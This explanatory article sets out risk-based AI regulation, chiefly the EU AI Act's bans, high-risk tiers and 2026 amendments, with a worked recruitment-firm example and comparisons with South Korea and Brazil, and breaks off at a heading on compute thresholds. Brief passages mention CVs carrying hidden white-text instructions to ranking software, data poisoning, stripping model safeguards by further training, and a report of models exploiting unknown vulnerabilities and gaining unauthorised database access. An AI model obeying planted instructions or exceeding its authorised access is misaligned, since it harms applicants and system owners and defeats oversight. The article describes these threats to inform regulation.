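# Risk-based regulation of AI systems: the case for it, how it works and the alternatives

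## What risk-based regulation means and where it comes from

Risk-based regulation means writing and enforcing laws so that the burden on a company, product or activity rises with the harm it could do. Regulators of food, banks, workplaces and pollution were using it well before legislators applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). It is now the usual starting point for AI law, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and several American proposals are based on it.

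A spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants illustrate the reasoning. Both sort incoming text, perhaps with much the same statistical technique, but their errors have different consequences. When a spam filter errs, a wanted message lands in a folder where the recipient can usually find it. When the ranking program errs, a qualified person loses the chance of an interview, probably never learns why, and may meet the same error at every employer that bought the software. If the errors fall mainly on women or on one ethnic group, the result is discrimination on a larger scale than any single recruiter could cause. Requiring bias tests, documentation and human review for both programs would waste money on the spam filter, while requiring nothing for either would leave the applicants unprotected. The EU AI Act therefore classes recruitment software as high-risk and places almost no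 requirements on spam filters.

### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is anything that could cause harm: a toxic chemical, a weak levee, a ranking system with a bias against older applicants. Exposure is the extent to which people come into contact with the hazard, so a biased ranking system that sits unused on a server is a hazard without exposure. Risk combines the chance of harm with its seriousness. Formal analysis multiplies the two:

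risk = probability × severity

When many people face the same hazard, the analyst multiplies again by the number of people. In an invented example, a ranking system handles 20,000 qualified applicants a year and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 of them, at an average loss of €3,000 each. The expected harm is 20,000 × 0.01 × €3,000, or €600,000 a year. A spam filter that handles 10 million wanted messages a year and misfiles 1 in 100, at a cost of €0.50 each, makes 500 times as many mistakes, but its expected harm is only €50,000 a year.

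Calculating an expected loss requires a probability, and sometimes nobody has one. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), cites the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from "unmeasurable uncertainty". Workplace accidents are a measurable risk. Julia Black and Robert Baldwin point out in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (2010) that Britain's Health and Safety Executive can estimate where workers will slip and trip, because such injuries recur constantly and firms must report them. Now suppose that a new kind of AI system could cause a €10 billion disaster, and that informed people put the yearly chance anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then between €100,000 and €10 million a year, and there is no accident record to narrow the range. Some critics think such unmeasurable uncertainty defeats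 risk management altogether.

### Two meanings of "risk-based"

Risk-based regulation can refer to how a regulator decides where to spend its time. Every firm is subject to the same rules, but inspectors cannot enforce every rule in every firm, so they concentrate on the firms where they expect the most trouble. In Black and Baldwin's account, the regulator first decides what it wants to protect and how much failure it will tolerate. It then scores each firm on how dangerous its business is by nature and how well its managers control the danger, and assigns inspectors according to the scores. Some regulators use three grades; the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial supervisor, used fifteen. In 2005 a government review led by Philip Hampton recommended the approach for all British regulators, and it later became a statutory duty.

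Food safety went through the same change. European directives used to require inspections and accept nothing else as adequate control. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the later approach to meat, in which farmers and abattoirs share information about risks in the food chain, and any animal or carcass that shows signs of risk is examined further. Inspectors can measure the risk to public health by the presence of bacteria such as salmonella. Fry suggests that the scandal over "mad cow" disease may explain why the sector adopted this method.

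In finance, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds, began to work this way in 1999, with a model it adapted from its Canadian and British counterparts. It states openly that some failures are inevitable and that its job is to make them less likely, which few regulators can say comfortably. In *Risk-based regulation* (2010), a study of eleven regulators in four countries, Black concludes that the method requires regulators to take risks themselves, because sending inspectors to the worst firms means tolerating some failures among the rest, and how many they tolerate depends on politics.

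The financial crisis of 2007–9 damaged the reputation of risk-based regulation, especially in Britain. In Black and Baldwin's account, supervisors had scored banks one at a time and missed dangers across the whole system. They had trusted banks and credit-rating agencies to judge complex products, under a government that praised its own "light touch". Some regulators who reviewed old assessments also found that their staff had overrated firms' internal controls by about 30%. A supervisor who visited every bank equally often could have missed all the same problems, so the crisis counts against firm-by-firm scoring and political leniency more than against setting priorities.

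Even when risk scores are accurate, spending enforcement money on the company with the highest score does not always reduce risk the most. Black and Baldwin imagine two companies. Millco presents 80 units of risk, but it is well organised and occupies one site, so £5,000 of enforcement brings it down to 20. Scatterco presents 90 units across many badly run sites, and the same £5,000 brings it down only to 70. A regulator that always chooses the highest score would spend the money on Scatterco and reduce risk by 20 units instead of 60.

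The other meaning of "risk-based" is that the law itself sets stricter duties for riskier products, and these apply whether or not a regulator inspects them. American food law did this long ago. The Delaney Clause of 1958 in effect banned any food additive that research showed might cause cancer, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows hormones in beef up to set limits. Financial supervision in Australia and Canada is similar, in that a high risk score commits the supervisor to a particular kind of intervention. For AI, grading duties by risk is the main idea. *Between risk management and proportionality* (Mahler, 2022) describes the European Commission's original proposal as regulating the development and use of AI by level of risk, with the levels serving as thresholds.

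The two meanings have a common ancestry (Kaminski calls the draft AI Act "a clear descendant" of the British approach), but mistakes are harder to correct under one than the other. A supervisor who misjudges a bank can change its score at the next review, whereas a product that legislators put in the wrong class stays there until somebody amends the law or its annexes. The advantage of a graded law is that a company can read it and know its duties before it spends money on development, which it can't do with a confidential score. It is hard to tell from the label "risk-based" alone which of these trade-offs a regime has made. Fry finds no agreed set of practices behind the label, and notes that even food inspectors in different EU countries, working under identical rules, measure risk in different ways.

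### Models of risk regulation and their baggage

Risk regulation is the broader term for any attempt to prevent or reduce significant risks, whether or not it grades them. Kaminski identifies at least four models. The first is heavily quantitative and was developed by American agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials measure a harm and weigh the cost of reducing it against the benefit. The second, used in the US National Environmental Policy Act, makes risk assessment a tool of democratic oversight. Those responsible for a project must publish an environmental impact statement before it starts so that the public can argue about it, though the Act sets no limit on the damage. The third, the British model, directs enforcement according to risk, as Hampton recommended. In the fourth, enterprise risk management, companies continuously find and reduce risks internally, often with official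 guidance such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

These models conflict, most visibly in the impact assessment, a written study of the harm a system could do and how to prevent it. In the environmental tradition, it is a public document that people can object to. Under a central regulator, it is closer to a weaker form of licence application. Inside a company, it is a working paper that staff keep revising. Companies argue that they will examine themselves less candidly if outsiders can read the result, and a full public consultation is too expensive to repeat throughout a system's life. People who call for impact assessments can therefore want nearly opposite things. Kaminski doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf when no outsider checks.

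Kaminski argues more broadly that treating a harm as a risk is a choice. It shifts attention from a victim to something that may happen in the future, is spread over a population, and usually comes with a benefit that makes it seem worth accepting. Legislators who adopt this way of thinking also take on what Kaminski calls its "policy baggage", the tools and known problems that risk regulation has accumulated in other fields.

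One problem with risk-based regulation is that it tends to focus on fixing a technology without asking whether anyone should use it. Kaminski's example is NarxCare, software that American health services use to flag patients who may misuse prescription drugs. Critics warn that it could disadvantage women, and one legal scholar found no scientific evidence that such monitoring programmes reduce overdose deaths. Yet the debate has focused on making these tools less biased, and hardly anyone proposes to stop using them.

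Measurement causes another problem. An engineer can test whether a model is accurate, but people disagree about what "fair" means. Some lawyers think it requires treating everyone identically, while others think it requires attention to the groups that identical treatment leaves behind. Choosing a fairness metric means choosing between these views, even though it will look like a technical decision. Regulators of food additives made a similar judgment when they used a factor of one hundred to convert results from animals to humans, a number based more on intuition than on science. Finally, risk regulation seldom provides compensation for harm.

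The complaint that risk regulation endlessly repairs AI systems is strong against a statute that only requires assessments, but much weaker against one that also bans some uses, as the EU AI Act does. Kaminski does not propose abandoning risk regulation, since other legal tools also fit AI poorly. *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a Lawfare summary of the same argument, recommends relying less narrowly on impact assessments and using more of the available legal tools.

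### The instruments

The table runs from the lightest instrument to the heaviest, with examples mostly from older fields.

| Instrument | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give buyers, users or the public certain facts | EU labels on food that contains genetically modified organisms |
| Impact assessment | Study possible harm in writing and plan how to prevent it | US environmental impact statements |
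| Audit | Let a reviewer check the system or the records | A Washington State bill under which the state's chief information officer would audit public agencies' AI systems |
| Mandatory standard | Meet a fixed level of safety or performance | US limits on hormones in beef |
| Licence | Get permission before sale or use | FDA approval of medicines |
| Prohibition | Do not sell or use the product | The Delaney Clause on additives that may cause cancer |

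The order is only approximate, because a strict standard can cost a company more than an easy licence. Some instruments also fall outside it. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under supervision, with protection from enforcement during the trial. Recalls, compulsory off-switches and emergency plans apply once a product is in use. Kaminski compared five European and American laws, bills and frameworks for AI and found that most relied on assessment, none created a true licensing regime, and all made too little use of off-switches and emergency plans.

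### Advance rules, liability and the chain of responsibility

Most of these instruments are advance (*ex ante*) rules, which impose duties before any harm occurs. Liability applies afterwards (*ex post*), when a court orders whoever caused the harm to pay for it. Supporters of advance rules argue that people injured by an AI system will struggle to prove what caused the injury, that expert witnesses are expensive, and that many small losses spread over many people never reach a court. An advance rule can also change a system's design before anyone gets hurt. But liability compensates the victim, which a fine or a failed audit does not, and regulators can learn from the outcomes of cases what their rules missed. A company that expects to pay damages also has a reason to take care beforehand.

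A country can have both regulation and liability law, although they sometimes conflict. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices preempted, or displaced, claims under state law. An injured patient could therefore lose the right to sue because a regulator had already approved the device.

The law must specify who must comply, and an AI product often has several companies behind it. Suppose one firm trains a large language model, a second builds applicant-ranking software on it, and a supermarket chain uses the software to hire staff. The language model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning it can do many tasks and other companies can build it into many systems. Both the firm that trained it and the software company are providers, because each developed a product and put it on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain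 is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

People disagree about where along this chain the law should intervene. Supporters of rules for models say that safeguards at the training stage reduce the danger in every later use, including misuse. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that safer parts do not necessarily add up to less harm, and compares AI with Hurricane Katrina. The failed levee was the obvious hazard, and its replacement was part of a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But depleted public services and crumbling infrastructure, which a better levee does not fix, also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, a well-tested model can still do damage at the supermarket if the hiring managers never question its rankings. The comparison shows why a law that covers only the model may miss much of the harm,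 though it does not show that rules for models are useless, since New Orleans did need a levee.

There are six competing positions on how to govern AI. One grades duties by how a system is used, and another places them on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Three others see less need for new rules set in advance and would rely on existing law and sector regulators, on liability, or on voluntary standards and private auditors. The sixth would give rights to the people affected by automated decisions. Many proposals combine several of these positions, but supporters of the different positions disagree about whether the dangers justify acting before harm occurs, whether anyone can classify risk in advance, and how much the rules achieve for what they cost.

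## Rules graded by use: the EU AI Act and similar laws

The case for use-based rules rests mainly on the contrast between the spam filter and the program that ranks job applicants, and a similar contrast can arise within a single technology. Software that reads faces can be used to wake a driver who is falling asleep or to show a manager which employees looked resentful in a meeting. A law that regulated the software itself would have to burden the first use or permit the second, so supporters want legal duties to depend on the use. The EU AI Act is the fullest attempt to write such a law.

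The Act determines what a system is for by its "intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company can therefore describe the purpose narrowly to stay out of a stricter class. The provider of a high-risk system must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but such misuse does not put a system in the high-risk class.

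Article 7 lists eleven factors that the European Commission, the EU's executive, must weigh before it adds a use to the high-risk list. A few concern the software, such as how independently it acts, but most concern the position of the people affected: whether they can realistically opt out, whether the organisation using the system has power over them, and how easily anyone can reverse the result. Job applicants are badly placed on all three counts, and an engineer could not discover this by studying the software that ranks them.

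Supporters also argue for one law across all sectors because it can cover both products whose safety checks overlook AI and products that have no safety checks. EU law already requires safety checks on lifts, toys and medical devices, but legislators wrote most of those rules with other hazards in mind. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists the risks specific to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. No product-safety law covered recruitment software, although discrimination and data-protection law apply to it.

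A single law also gives the EU's 27 countries one set of rules, so a provider can assess a system once and sell it in all of them. Voluntary guidelines could not do this, because each country could still pass its own law. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes that regulators around the world have mostly published ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. Member states may still give workers stronger protection, restrict police facial recognition further, and write their own penalty rules within the Act's ceilings.

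### How the Act sorts systems

The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A provider outside Europe must comply if it sells in the EU or if somebody uses its system's output there. The Act exempts military and national-security systems, systems built solely for scientific research, and people who use AI privately. It also exempts free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency rules.

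Article 5 bans ten practices. It prohibits manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, and exploiting their age, disability or social situation, where this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or to treatment in an unrelated setting, and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Four more bans deal mainly with faces and bodies:

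- scraping facial images from the internet or CCTV footage, without a specific target, to build recognition databases
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- deducing a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data
- identifying people live and at a distance in public places for law enforcement

Legislators added the remaining two in 2026. They cover systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material.

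The ban on live identification by police is the least absolute. Officers may use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must first have passed a law that allows this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can begin at once but must request approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete everything they collected.

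A system that Article 5 allows may still be high-risk. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can fall into that class, one of which depends on existing product law. Under it, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if that product must undergo an outside assessment before sale. The listed laws include those on toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component. Since the 2026 amendments, the Act has expressly excluded components that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends, such as software that predicts where the next passengers are waiting, unless their failure would endanger somebody.

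Cars, aircraft, ships and trains are in a separate part of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly. Officials must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when they write the detailed rules for each sector. The 2026 amendments moved industrial machinery into this group to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. This change is a partial setback for supporters of a single law for every sector.

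The other route is Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas.

| Area | Examples of high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating or electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding admissions; marking; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Filtering applications; evaluating candidates; deciding promotions or dismissals; monitoring workers |
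| Essential services | Judging eligibility for benefits; scoring credit; pricing life and health insurance; ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating evidence; lie detection; assessing the risk of reoffending |
| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to research and apply the law; influencing how people vote |

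The list often treats similar uses differently. It includes credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. A system that picks a face out of a crowd is high-risk, but one that only confirms a person's claimed identity is not. Software that plans a political campaign's logistics is also excluded, because voters are not directly exposed to its output.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet one of four conditions, illustrated here with recruitment software. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as filing applications by vacancy. It may improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of an interview report. It may flag scores that depart from a recruiter's usual pattern, provided that it does not replace or influence the recruiter's assessment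 without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work, such as translating an application before anybody assesses it.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, reliability or performance at work. The core products in recruitment, credit and insurance can therefore rarely use the exemption, because customers buy them to evaluate people.

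The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database, and show the authorities its reasoning if they ask. The 2026 amendments kept the register but require less information in each entry. Separately, any law built on categories has a serious problem if providers often classify their systems wrongly.

Article 7 lets the Commission revise Annex III without new legislation. It can add a use that falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed, and it can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a change within three months and can extend that period by another three. But the Commission cannot add a ninth area. Companion chatbots for lonely adults, for example, fit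 none of the eight, so only legislators could make them high-risk, even if they proved very harmful. The Commission must review the list every year and report by August 2028 on whether the Act needs new areas.

Article 50 sets transparency duties for certain AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and the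 law firm COBALT reports that the Commission has issued guidelines to help companies follow them. A voluntary code of practice covers the marking of AI-generated content.

The Act requires almost nothing for all other systems, including spam filters and most business software. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skill to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level as far as they could, but the 2026 version states that they need not guarantee any particular level. General-purpose AI models have their own rules, which apply regardless of what anyone later builds with the model.

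Legislators judged the probability and severity of harm in advance for whole categories of use, so nobody has to calculate them to place a particular system in a class. A system that ranks fifty job applications a year for a family business is therefore in the same class as one that ranks five million, although the expected harm is very different.

### Four systems in one recruitment firm

A hypothetical recruitment firm has 60 employees and a yearly turnover of €10 million. It buys four products: a program that ranks CVs, a chatbot for customers, a spam filter, and a tool that watches employees through their webcams and reports their emotions.

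The CV ranker is high-risk. Annex III lists systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates, and a ranker can't qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption because it profiles applicants. The software company that sells it is the provider and has most of the duties, while the recruitment firm has the rest as the deployer. All of these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

The chatbot answers clients' questions about fees and vacancies, so it falls only under the transparency rules. Its provider must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. The firm has almost no duties as long as it uses the chatbot only for this purpose. If the firm adapted it to interview candidates and score their answers, the system would become high-risk under the employment category, and the firm would probably take on the provider's duties too.

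The spam filter brings no duties beyond the general one on AI literacy.

The emotion tool has been illegal since 2 February 2025. The vendor may not sell it for this purpose and the firm may not use it, even if it is accurate and the employees have consented. If a shop used the same tool on its customers, the tool would be high-risk instead of banned, and the shop would have to tell them about it. The Act treats employees differently because they depend on the employer monitoring them.

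### What a high-risk system must satisfy

The company that makes the CV ranker must meet the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15 before it puts the product on the market, and keep meeting them afterwards.

A company that sells a system for ranking applicants needs a risk management system (Article 9), which the Act describes as a continuous process over the ranking system's whole life. The company must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must then remove risks through design where technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training about the remainder, in that order of preference. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. The remaining risk must be "acceptable",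 but the Act does not define the term or set a numerical limit, such as a maximum share of qualified applicants that the system may wrongly reject.

Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the ranker to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting of use, so a ranker trained on American CVs and sold in Portugal might not meet this requirement. The company must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and try to correct them. To find out whether the ranker marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, the company needs to know which applicants belong to it, but data-protection law restricts the use of such information. The Act therefore allows the company to process sensitive data to detect bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, nobody else receives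 the sensitive data, and the company deletes them once it has corrected the bias.

Three further articles deal with documentation. Technical documentation (Article 11) must explain, among other things, what the system is designed to optimise, which trade-offs the designers made and where the data came from. Small companies may use a simplified form. The ranker must record events automatically (Article 12), so that if an applicant complains, someone can reconstruct what happened. It must also come with instructions (Article 13) that explain to the recruitment firm how accurate the system is, when it may become unreliable and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

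Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Recruiters must be able to understand the ranker's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. For systems that identify people at a distance, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Job applicants have no comparable protection, so one recruiter who glances at the ranking and agrees with it may satisfy the Act's wording.

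Finally, Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company must state the ranker's accuracy figures in the instructions. It must protect the ranker against attacks such as data poisoning, in which somebody tampers with the training data, and against inputs crafted to mislead it, such as a CV with instructions to the software hidden in white text. If the ranker continues to learn in use, the company must also guard against feedback loops, in which past rankings are used as evidence for future ones.

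Most of these requirements depend on imprecise adjectives such as "appropriate", "sufficient" and "acceptable". The legislators did this deliberately, because one law has to cover lie detectors, exam marking and heart monitors, and no single accuracy figure could suit them all. They left the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the Commission requests from European standards bodies. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards are late, which is a main reason the high-risk rules are late too.

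### Provider and deployer

The Act places most duties on the provider, because only the provider can change the design. Besides meeting the seven requirements, the ranker's provider must run a quality management system with written procedures for everything from data handling to staff responsibilities. It must also keep its documentation for ten years, monitor how the product performs after sale, report serious incidents, and correct, disable or recall a ranker that breaks the rules.

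The recruitment firm has fewer duties, set out in Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent and trained people in charge of oversight, make sure that any data it feeds in are relevant and representative, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the ranker presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. An employer that uses such a system on its own workforce must inform the workers and their representatives beforehand. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

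A deployer can become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the recruitment firm cancels its subscription to the ranker and sets up a general-purpose assistant to score applications instead. On a plain reading of Article 25, the firm has changed the assistant's purpose and must now meet all the obligations that the ranker's maker had, from data governance to technical documentation. A firm of 60 people could hardly do this without help. The original provider must normally cooperate and supply information, but according to Osborne Clarke's text, it doesn't have to if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. Providers of general-purpose tools therefore have an obvious reason to rule out those uses in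 their terms.

### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Before selling a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which toys and electrical goods also carry in Europe. It usually has to register Annex III systems in the EU database too.

In seven of the eight Annex III areas, providers check their own systems against the Act, and no outside body reviews them before sale. This covers systems that rank applicants, mark exams, score credit or help to decide asylum claims. Biometrics is the only area where a provider may need a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. Even there, a provider that fully applies harmonised standards can choose to do the assessment itself. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own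 sector's law, so an outside assessor generally examines the AI in a medical device along with the rest of the device.

Kaminski doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf without outside checks, and that doubt applies to self-assessment. Its defenders can reply that it is normal for many products with a CE mark, and that there are not yet enough qualified assessors. A provider that signs the declaration also takes legal responsibility for its contents, and must hand over the evidence if an authority asks. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other seven areas if self-assessment proves ineffective. Until then, outside scrutiny in those areas depends largely on whether national authorities ask for the evidence.

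A provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

Article 99 caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. The cap is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The recruitment firm therefore risks at most €700,000 for the emotion tool and €300,000 for neglecting its duties as deployer of the ranker. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €140 million and €60 million for the same breaches. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which may cost a provider more than the fine.

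### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The European Union explained that technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The Act now takes effect in these stages:

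| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; the general rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
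| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products |

As of December 2026, the part of the Act that best represents regulation by use is not yet in force, so any judgment of how well it works is a prediction.

The delay also enlarges an exemption for existing products. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A CV ranker launched in November 2027 could stay on the market this way for years. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, but it rewards companies for launching early and for leaving a flawed design alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

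The two new bans respond to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. A provider may not sell a system whose purpose is to make such images, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make the forbidden material. The ban on non-consensual images covers realistic depictions of identifiable people, so it excludes cartoons.

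The rule on safeguards is an exception to the principle that duties depend on how a system is used. The provider of a general image generator can break Article 5 because of what the system can do, even though it has a lawful purpose and most of its users do not want to abuse it. The legislators evidently thought that prosecuting individual users would not be enough. People who want rules for the most capable models make a similar argument about far larger dangers.

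The amendments also made smaller changes. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may now process sensitive data to look for bias under the same safeguards as providers of high-risk systems. Small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown the small-business category, now face the lower of the two maximum fines, except for banned practices. For a company with a turnover of €120 million, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties fell from €15 million to €3.6 million. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers covered by it don't have to meet the duplicate requirement.

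Some enforcement has moved from national authorities to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office now has sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide. They also supervise most deployers. The recruitment firm's chatbot stays under national supervision if it runs on an unrelated company's model, while the model company's own assistant comes under the AI Office.

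The office can also investigate by demanding information, ordering a company to give access to its AI system, and entering business premises to copy or seal records. It can accept a company's promises to change and make them binding. Besides ordinary fines, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. If a national authority suspects a breach by one of these companies, the office has four months to state whether it will act. Central supervision should prevent a large developer from relying on the most lenient national authority, but it also concentrates the hardest cases in one office. The regulation calls for adequate staff and money but guarantees no particular amount.

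### The top tier in South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, but the government will not impose fines for at least the first year. Its top tier is "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights in areas the Act lists. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, school assessment, public services, and decisions such as hiring and lending. Unlike the European Commission, the South Korean government can add areas by decree. A company can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact.

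In this tier, companies must plan how to manage risk and protect users, arrange human supervision, and keep records of what they have done. They must also be able to explain, as far as technically possible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training. The Korean Act encourages certification before sale but does not require anything like a conformity assessment.

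Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text resembles the European model. It bans systems that pose "excessive risk", including social scoring by public authorities, and defines high-risk systems by a list of uses and criteria for adding more. The list includes recruitment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, justice and border control. It also names medical diagnosis and autonomous vehicles, for which the EU relies on product law. High-risk systems require documentation, testing, human oversight, measures against discriminatory bias, and an algorithmic impact assessment whose conclusions the public can read, except for trade secrets.

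The recruitment firm's CV ranker is high-risk in the EU, and would probably be high-risk in Brazil and in the top tier in South Korea. South Korea's Act has no list of banned practices, however, so an employer there could not break it merely by using the emotion tool to monitor staff for signs of resentment.

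## Rules for the developers of the most capable models

Supporters of rules for frontier models accept that duties should depend partly on how a model is used. But they also want the law to cover the model itself and the company that trains it, because some dangers exist before anyone has chosen a use.

An early statement of this view is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and a large group of co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. Its argument starts from how developers make these models. A language model picks up abilities, such as finding flaws in software, by learning from an enormous amount of text, and its developer finds out afterwards, by testing, what it can do. Some abilities come to light only after release, when users try things that the testers did not. This is a problem for a law graded by use, which classifies systems by their intended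 purpose. Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list ordinary coding assistants, and that would not change if one turned out to be good at breaking into hospital networks. Criminals who used it for that would not comply with the Act's rules for deployers.

Anderljung and colleagues add that a dangerous ability is hard to contain once a model is available. Users find ways around safeguards. A model is also a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it, remove its safeguards with a little further training and run it privately. If the developer publishes the file or someone steals it, no regulator can recall it. By contrast, the provider of a faulty CV ranker can stop the harm by withdrawing it.

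Even rules that apply from a model's release may come too late. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's frontier law, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A law that applies only once a product is on sale does not cover a model that its developer is still testing or uses only internally.

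Regulating the developers is also more practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States debate. A regulator can get to know five companies, but not every business that builds on their models. Most of those businesses, including the recruitment firm with 60 employees, could not test a model for knowledge of biological weapons even if the law required it.

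The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue more generally in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that legislators should regulate AI as a technology and not only its applications, because some of the dangers come from the technology itself and arise wherever people use it.

A good argument for use-based rules is that restricting a model affects legitimate users as well as criminals. The knowledge that helps a criminal attack a hospital network also helps the hospital repair it, and a developer often cannot tell which of the two is asking. Rules for models also cannot make hiring managers question a system's ranking of applicants. The case for rules on models is therefore strongest when they supplement rules on use and apply only where the possible harm is very large and hard to reverse.

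### Compute thresholds

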